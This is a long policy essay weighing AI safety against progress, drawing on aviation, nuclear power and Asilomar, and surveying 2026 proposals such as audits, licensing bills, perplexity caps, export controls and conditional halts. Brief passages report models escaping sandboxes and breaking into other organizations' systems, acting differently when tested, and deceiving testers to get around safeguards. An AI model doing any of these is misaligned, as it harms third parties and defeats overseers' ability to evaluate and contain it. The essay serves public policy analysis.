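Much safety research takes place inside the companies racing to build AI, which seems odd if that research can speed up the race. In a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared this to a world where Greenpeace and Exxon belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Many safety researchers think the best hope is to delay superintelligence, yet they work for the companies trying to build it, and some have founded such companies.

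Alexander's main reason for cooperating is that a public campaign to shame AI developers would do most damage to the companies most sensitive to it, which in his view were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful rivals would take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The dates were invented, and he admitted that safety research might be transformed during a delay of thirty years. The choice depends on whether having a careful company build superintelligence first would lower the risk more than the extra years of research would.

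Cooperating with AI companies also has practical benefits. The companies pay for safety teams and let them study the newest models, and they might agree to common rules on publishing dangerous results. The safety field also recruits from AI researchers, who might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists if it turned against the companies. Alexander thought the case for doing so was "pretty slim".

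His own history of the industry gives some reason for doubt. He speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful team so that nobody would need to race. OpenAI's founders also worried about safety, but they probably began the race by starting a second company. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic as a more careful alternative, which added a third competitor. Each decision might have made sense if a race was inevitable, but together they helped create it.

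A reply published by AI Impacts, a research group, gives a less strategic explanation for why safety researchers and the companies get along. Its author thinks both want a technological utopia that AGI will help to build, and disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to control. On this view, safety researchers are like environmentalists who want cleaner oil pipelines, so it is no surprise that their work often advances capability too. The author would like more people to act like those who promote other sources of energy, by working directly on problems such as disease and aging without accepting that someone has to build AGI first.

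## What aviation, nuclear power and gene splicing show

AI is too new to show what decades of safety rules do to a technology, so people on every side use evidence from older ones. Ralston cites aviation, which grew as it became safer. Crawford thinks fear of accidents held back nuclear power. Haldar's preferred example is gene splicing, where scientists wrote their own rules.

### Safer flights and more of them

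American aviation companies asked the government to regulate them. In the early 1920s, the United States did not require planes to pass a federal inspection or pilots to hold a federal license. FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the first federal aviation regulator, describes how investors in air transport pressed for safety standards. Many of them thought the public would not trust flying without federal rules, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and promote the industry.

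Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman). Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 0.09. That rate covers only Western-built jets and excludes an Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes that crash and propeller planes, and its figures give a rate of 0.21.

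The table sets the risk of dying each time a passenger boards a plane, from MIT News' *Study*, beside Airbus's count of jet flights.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Jet flights a year (year of count) |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 8.3 million (1975) |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 11.2 million (1985) |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 15.8 million (1995) |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 23 million (2005) |
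| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 30.7 million (2015) |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 35.2 million (2025) |

If flying were still as dangerous as it was from 1968 to 1977, about 14,000 passengers would die each year across today's five billion boardings, the equivalent of a large airliner crashing every week. Fewer people would probably fly at that risk. Cheaper fares and higher incomes also brought in passengers, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from safety, but traffic grew fourfold under extensive safety rules.

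Much of the improvement in airline safety came from new technology. The latest generation of jets has computers that keep pilots from pushing a plane past its safe limits. Over the past ten years, these jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the generation before. Airbus makes such planes and has an interest in the comparison, and airlines that fly older jets may also spend less on training. Still, an airline that bought the more advanced plane usually got the safer one too, so progress and safety were complements here.

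### How aviation learns from failure

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance to land. Several weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's (Jackman 2016, *NASA’s ASRS Marking 40 Years*). The government then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. The system has collected more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Analysts remove the names from reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers some protection from fines and the loss of licenses to people who file them.

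A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes and can criticize the FAA as freely as it criticizes an airline. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes a 2022 seaplane crash that killed ten people. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controlled the plane's pitch. The manufacturer rewrote its manual, and mechanics must now fit a new ring whenever they take that mechanism apart. Recipients don't have to adopt the board's recommendations, but they must respond formally. According to an FAA fact sheet quoted by the aviation journalist Pimentel, the two agencies agree about 80% of the time.

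Fear of lawsuits could easily ruin this system by giving companies a reason to hide what they know. US law therefore bars the use of the board's accident reports in suits for damages, as NTSB's *Lessons Learned and Lives Saved* explains. Victims can still sue using other evidence, so a crash remains very expensive for whoever caused it.

The system does fail. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, other planes of the same type kept flying, and the same flaw brought down a second one in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Many governments also neglect their duty to report on accidents. IATA found that they had properly completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023.

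### What certification costs

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of plane, the FAA must certify the design. Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because companies do much of the certification work while designing the plane. One writer for General Aviation News (2012) guessed $25 million for a small plane, compared with $150,000 for a light-sport aircraft under simpler rules. A month later, the same publication reported that industry officials put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million for a new aircraft.

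If the higher figure is right, a company that sells 100 small planes has to add $250,000 to the price of each. A company that sells 5,000 airliners could spend $1 billion on certification and add only $200,000 to each, a tiny part of the price. So the same kind of rule can be a minor expense in one market and stop new products in another. In 2012, the average small plane in the United States was 40 years old, and the major manufacturers were still building on designs from 1980 or earlier.

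FAA (2011) conceded that rules increasingly aimed at complex planes had burdened simple ones, whose designs usually carry little risk. Two years later, an industry-led committee proposed changes meant to double safety and halve the cost, according to AOPA's *FAA*. The FAA adopted new rules in 2016 that specify the result a design must achieve and leave the method to the manufacturer. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the agency had no measures of the rules' effect, so it is unclear whether they work. Certification is also only part of the problem, and Plane & Pilot's *Going Direct* predicted that liability costs would keep prices high whatever the FAA did.

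### Nuclear construction in the United States and South Korea

The best evidence that safety rules can damage both progress and safety comes from nuclear power. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. They used the "overnight" cost, which excludes interest, as if each plant were built in one night. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that this cost rose in the United States from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after 1979, the year a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Construction times rose from about four years to well over twelve.

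South Korean costs fell throughout, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. The Science Council for Global Initiatives gives an older figure of $2,333 per kilowatt for one Korean design. The three researchers concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

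Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) dispute this in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs seem to have fallen in the modern era, and that the Korean figures come from the national utility without an independent audit. They also object to leaving out interest, which adds much more to the cost when a project runs late. If a plant costs $4,000 per kilowatt, spread evenly over construction, and the builder borrows at 8%, interest adds about $900 per kilowatt over five years of construction and about $2,900 over thirteen.

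### How much of the increase came from regulation

Regulators greatly increased their requirements after Three Mile Island. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and those plants had the worst delays and cost increases. A new rule is especially expensive halfway through construction because engineers must redesign what they have already built while interest accumulates.

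But costs were climbing earlier. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found costs rose 15 to 20% between March 1967 and March 1968, long before the heaviest regulation. Koomey and colleagues add that utilities had made 40% of their cancellations before the accident. The Cato Institute notes that costs also rose substantially in France, Canada and West Germany in the 1970s and 1980s, though less than in the United States. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules only partly explained the rising cost of containment buildings.

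American builders sometimes did much better under the same regulator. St. Lucie 2, in Florida, took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt. South Korea had one utility that designed, built and ran its plants, and it repeated a standard design descended from an American one. Its low costs may make its record look better than it was, though. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and the government shut down several reactors. By then, Western builders had also gone so long without building that they had to rebuild their supply chains, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020).

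Regulation therefore probably explains a large part of the gap, especially where requirements changed during construction, but nobody has isolated its share. The Korean and Florida plants suggest that stable rules and repeated designs can keep costs down even when standards are strict.

### The deaths that nuclear power prevents

If rules make nuclear power so expensive that utilities burn coal instead, people die from the smoke. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than 1,100 deaths a year, mainly from the coal plants that ran more in their place.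 Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million deaths would have been prevented if nuclear costs had kept falling as they did in the early years. His estimate requires a long extrapolation from a few early plants, and Koomey and colleagues doubt that anything about later plants can be inferred from them.

The German deaths followed from a political decision to close working plants, and construction rules had little to do with them. Still, all the estimates suggest that when governments judge the safety of nuclear power, they give too little weight to the harm from burning coal instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor safety in 1975 from an agency that had also promoted nuclear power. The commission would be blamed for a meltdown, but nobody blames it when a utility builds a coal plant, so it has good reason to keep adding requirements. In 2024, Congress told it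 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Liability is lopsided too, since the nuclear industry must pay for an accident up to a legal cap, while coal companies pay almost nothing for the people their smoke kills.

At existing nuclear plants, safety and output improved together. After Three Mile Island, the utilities saw that one company's accident could close everyone's reactors, so they set up an institute through which they could inspect each other's plants and share lessons. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. A well-run reactor has fewer emergencies and shutdowns. Safety conflicted with progress mostly in the building of new plants.

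### The halt on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared that splicing could turn a harmless microbe into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg, who had made some of the first spliced DNA, met with seven colleagues in April 1974. On July 26, the journal *Science* published their letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the work until a conference could assess the danger. The resulting pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and scientists universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

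The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They had little data, and some prominent participants objected, but the conference decided that work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and many required bacteria too weak to survive outside them. As the experiments continued without causing harm, the NIH began to relax the guidelines.

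Genentech, an early biotechnology company, opened in 1976, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, but he attributes the delay to the difficulty of the science. He credits Asilomar with winning the public's trust, because the people raising the alarm had the most to lose from a halt, and reporters watched them argue. Congress passed no restrictive law. But public trust didn't extend to every use, and some countries that accept drugs made by gene splicing still ban crops made the same way.

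Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments with no documented harm to public health, and Berg reports that the original fears are now overwhelmingly seen as mistaken. The halt therefore probably prevented no disaster, so it provides almost no evidence that a pause can avert a catastrophe. It does provide good evidence that a short pause need not cripple a technology.

The moratorium held partly because few laboratories could do the work. Most of them relied on public grants, so anyone who defied it risked losing funding and reputation. Scientists also knew it would end soon and wanted to write the rules before politicians did. Almost nobody was making money from the technique yet, although Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium. But the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret military program to use genetics in biological weapons,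 and no outsider could have checked whether its scientists complied. The conference left biological warfare off its agenda.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Most AI failures today resemble aviation's smaller ones. When a model deletes a customer's files, the harm is limited and the customer complains. The developer can then correct the model for everyone at once, which no airline can do with its planes. A confidential reporting system would let an engineer at one lab warn all the other labs about a model that had deceived its testers. For failures like these, aviation's example is good reason to expect safety work to help the industry grow.

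The causes of AI failures are harder to find, though. Investigators could see that the seaplane had no lock ring, but a developer can rarely trace a model's bad decision to particular numbers among the billions it contains. A model's written reasoning is the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder, but AISI's tests suggest it is becoming less reliable as a record. Unlike a worn part, a model may also behave better when it recognizes a test.

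Liability should work well for ordinary accidents and badly for the largest, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. An AI regulator would also be tempted to keep adding rules, as the nuclear regulator was, since a patient who dies waiting for a cure seldom knows that a rule delayed it. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by requiring the agency to count the harm done by delay and to drop rules that experience shows are unnecessary, as the NIH did with gene splicing. They could also avoid the worst American mistake with nuclear power, changing the requirements for plants already under construction, by settling the requirements for a large training run before it starts.

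Of the three cases, Asilomar applies least well to AI. The 2023 pause letter called for AI labs to pause for six months, slightly less time than the biologists' moratorium lasted, and no lab stopped. The biologists who called for the moratorium were suspending their own experiments, while most people who signed the pause letter weren't training frontier models. AI companies also have customers, investors and rivals abroad. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, because economic interests and entrenched opposition had made agreement much harder. A pause would be easier for AI in one respect, because a large training run needs a data center, while a gene-splicing experiment needs only a small laboratory.

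### If nobody could learn from the first disaster

Aviation became safe because people learned from crashes. At the 1959 rate of 35 fatal accidents per million departures, there was about an even chance of a fatal accident in every 20,000 flights. People accepted this because each crash killed at most the people aboard and some on the ground. If any crash would have killed everyone on Earth, flying early jets would have been reckless, however safe flying later became.

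Proving that a risk is very low also takes a great many trials. IATA reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. An airline industry with no track record would need about 17 million flights in a row without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that its rate was lower than that. Developers of the first superintelligence couldn't run that many trials, so they would have to rely on theory and on evidence from weaker systems, which might not fail in the same way.

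Nuclear engineers built thick containment structures around American reactors in case a core melted, and when one partly melted at Three Mile Island, very little radiation escaped. They could design these structures from theory because they understood reactors well enough to know how much heat and pressure a melting core could produce. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate what a superintelligence could do, so they can't yet say how strong its containment would have to be.

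Excessive caution also does relatively less harm when the alternative might be extinction. Even a rule on AI that caused as many deaths as Lang's upper estimate would be worthwhile, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. But the rule would have to actually lower the risk, and much of what American utilities spent after 1979 was interest on unfinished plants, which didn't make any reactor safer.

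## Measures short of force and what each would cost

A person who sees a 10% risk of human extinction from AI should welcome a law that would remove a tenth of that risk, since it would save 80 million lives in expectation without the use of force. Such a person must choose between ignoring the danger and supporting force only if every milder measure either barely lowers the risk or has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Some critics of AI safety and some supporters of an enforced worldwide ban believe that no milder measure would do much good. In 2026, companies and politicians proposed enough of these measures, in enough detail, to check whether that is true.

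### Audits and internal controls

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The developer monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports.

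The companies also agreed to make sure that their models don't break into computer systems. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can release a model while its audit is still going on. The measure therefore slows progress very little and costs little more than salaries and fees, but an audit may find a problem only after customers have the model.

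Audits are useful for finding failures that a careful outsider could spot, such as a test environment with a route to the internet. They are much less useful against a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. People who expect years of warning before a catastrophe can reasonably value audits, but those who expect the first serious failure to be irrecoverable will see little benefit in them.

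Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute had told Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. It wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits. From the libertarian side, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House's voluntary approach "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open.

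Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but the question is fair because an AI company will choose and pay its auditors. American air crash investigators can criticize an airline freely because the airline doesn't choose or pay them.

### Approval before release

In 2026, the US government was already deciding when companies could release some models, though no law had set up licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the sequence of events. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June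 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

OpenAI therefore waited about twelve days. At the earlier example's rate of $10 million in lost profit per week, that delay would cost about $17 million, which is trivial compared with the damage from a serious accident. The cost to Anthropic was higher because it lost models that were already on sale.

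The administration reportedly finished a framework for these decisions in August but didn't publish it. The think tank's main complaint is that a president could use secret standards to favor a company in which his family had invested, or to give one party's campaign early access to the best models. Developers also can't comply with a rule they haven't seen. Yudkowsky defends state force as predictable and avoidable, and this system fails that test even though nobody has used violence.

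As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three bills that would put such decisions under a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
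| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before the release of any advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Representative Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would have required developers to report any loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving them to get around safeguards (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An analyst writing in *Congress moves at tech pace* calls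 it "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached. Visibility is most useful to people who would support a ban if they saw clear warnings, because a government would get those warnings from incident reports.

The July version would also have overridden some state laws. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, its supporters argued that uniform rules would let developers build technology instead of navigating red tape. Uniform rules would save companies money, since a company that has to satisfy fifty different laws pays for compliance fifty times and gets roughly the same safety. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would lose most of that saving because it lets stronger state laws stand. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July version, has not formally joined the new bill.

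The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the fear of superintelligence. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development. The act would deliberately trade progress in capabilities for safety. How much progress would be lost depends on where officials set the bounds, and they would have to choose with very little evidence about how much risk each step of progress adds.

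Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force, though the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. METR has found that, for recent models, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. If that pace continues, it will grow about 23-fold by the time most of the rules apply.

Representative Sara Jacobs defends the bill in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Crawford, who opposes any agency that must approve AI before release, would expect the agency's evaluators to keep finding new things to test. Supporters of a halt worry instead that evaluators will approve a dangerous model because nobody knows how to recognize one. Both could be right, in which case the agency would delay many harmless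 models and still approve a lethal one.

Some lawmakers argue that required safeguards would speed up AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the largest developers maintain the ability to shut their systems down. In a statement from Representative Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supports the act by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers that their competitors can't. This is plausible for an agent that might empty a company's bank account. But developers who expect that advantage don't need a law to make them build in a shutdown, so the law matters mainly for dangers that customers won't pay to avoid.

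### Limits that companies agree among themselves

Developers could also agree to slow down together. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, in a post quoted by Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company thought AI might soon design its own successors with little human help. The headline of Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* overstates this, because Anthropic asked for a way to slow down but did not call for a slowdown.

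Anthropic thought that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to someone else, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). A useful pause would need agreement from several well-funded labs and rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the labs would need a way to verify that their rivals had stopped.

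In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a similar statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In response, a bill announced by Representative Whitesides's office would direct the same Commerce Department center to track how far AI systems can develop new models by themselves.

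On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure for limits on AI. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

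The proposed measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. If a model gives probability p₁ to the correct first word fragment, p₂ to the correct second one, and so on for N fragments, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right fragment a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, so a limit would have to be precise to be useful.

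A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on compute, which is that it captures gains from better algorithms in the first stage of training. It misses gains from later stages. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would have done very little to slow OpenAI during those years.

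In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much such a cap would slow progress. He used 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit an equation that predicts a model's score on a broad capability index from its perplexity and release date. With perplexity held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models. A cap could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the plausible range for the remaining speed is 35 to 75% of the current rate.

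The real slowdown would probably be smaller. Developers who had reached the cap would put more effort into later training, and Ivanov doubts that his result applies directly to the leading companies' private models. He also points out that a lab might deliberately worsen its score. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he found perplexity inadequate as the basis for a limit. Labs test their models on different private code, so their scores aren't comparable. In his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores far higher on a capability index because of its later training. He fears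 that a cap would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying that this "may be a more dangerous path".

A cap that also covered later training would be harder to evade but would give up more progress. OpenAI's proposal also leaves out details that matter more than the choice of measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In reply, Kaplan at least suggests putting outside evaluators inside the labs.

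In September, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a training sandbox, and the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models. Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without a law requiring it to, but that competition makes it reluctant to do so often or for long.

Critics who favor stronger laws doubt that the companies will support binding versions of what they propose. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. Anthropic can consistently want a worldwide slowdown and oppose rules that bind only American companies.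 But opposing such rules also serves its commercial interests, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason is decisive.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Many Chinese developers got around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips in other countries.

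Export controls slow China without slowing the United States, so their effect on safety depends on how American companies use the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that China lags by around six months. If export controls stretched that to a year, American companies could spend the year on safety research without falling behind China. If they used it to race ahead instead, the controls would do nothing about the risk of an American system escaping human control. Export controls might also make China more willing to sabotage American projects, as in the standoff that Hendrycks and his coauthors describe.

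The chip controls mostly hurt Chinese users and Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Members of Congress complain that restricted chips still reach China. At hearings in early December, they questioned Huang about allegations that a company called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and he said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues. Better tracking of chips would reduce such diversion and help inspectors verify a joint halt, although the rivalry behind the controls makes China less likely to agree to one.

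### National halts and development abroad

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. It would leave existing data centers running, so it would slow AI down without stopping it. If a leading lab's computing power grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, and algorithms improve threefold, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the combined gain is twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. If the number of chips were frozen and algorithms kept improving at that rate, the gain would be threefold, or about 1.6 doublings. Measured in doublings, progress would continue at a bit less than half its previous rate. The shortage of chips would also affect hospitals and businesses that only want to run existing models.

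The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason argues that the definitions would criminalize AI that people already use. Any such ban is hard to define, because a definition limited to clear superintelligence would apply too late and a broader one would cover useful products. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would take away less of what customers use today.

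Both bills would apply only in the United States. If American companies stopped, some of their researchers and investors would probably move to countries where the work was still legal, and foreign competitors would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the world's most advanced systems would be improving again after around six months, with less cautious developers possibly in the lead. The United States would have given up much of its AI industry for a short delay. If it also blocked chip exports to countries without similar rules, the delay would last longer, but only until those countries could make enough chips themselves.

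A conditional halt avoids most of this because it takes effect only when other countries adopt the same one. Suppose the United States and China each value a race at 1, a joint halt at 3, halting alone at 0, and racing while the other halts at 4. Neither will halt first, although both would prefer a joint halt to a race. If each passes a law that takes effect only once the other has passed the same law, neither can end up halting alone, and both get 3 instead of 1.

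Each country could still cheat in secret, so the halt needs verification. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheater, after which both countries go back to racing. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d, or 4 − 3d, on average, and complying is worth 3. Complying is therefore worth more than cheating if d is greater than one third. With these invented numbers, even quite imperfect inspections would be enough, and no one would have to threaten an air raid, because the penalty for cheating is the end of the halt. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down, so the idea already has some organized support.

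This largely defeats the claim that the only options are to ignore the danger or use force. But someone who thinks a single hidden project could kill everyone won't be satisfied if inspectors catch one cheater in three, or even nine in ten, or if the penalty for cheating is a return to racing. They could still argue for an enforced ban, but they would first have to show that trade sanctions and a cutoff of chips would fail.

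### What the public would accept

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development for more safety. Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Given two options, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules.

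That question presupposes a trade-off, so people who think good rules would help AI spread can't say so. They will probably choose the rules because the alternative sounds reckless. When Gallup asked whether AI safety and security should be subject to rules, without mentioning speed, 97% agreed. The difference may be due to a few people caring about the delay or to other differences between the two questions.

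In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI or that it would go too far. Only 58% chose the first answer, and 21% the second. Many people worry about government overreach in general, and they could choose the second answer without saying they would give up safety. That is probably why support for caution looked weaker than in Gallup's poll, even though Pew's question didn't mention any downside to caution.

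The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, and 64% thought companies should either never develop superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable. The phrase "until proven safe" suggests that waiting will eventually produce proof, but whether it will is one of the main points in dispute. In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported on a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

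None of the questions from Gallup, Pew or the institute specifies how long the delay would be, how much it would lower the risk, or whether China would slow down too. A person could easily favor a one-year joint pause but oppose a ten-year American one, and Gallup's question does not distinguish between them.
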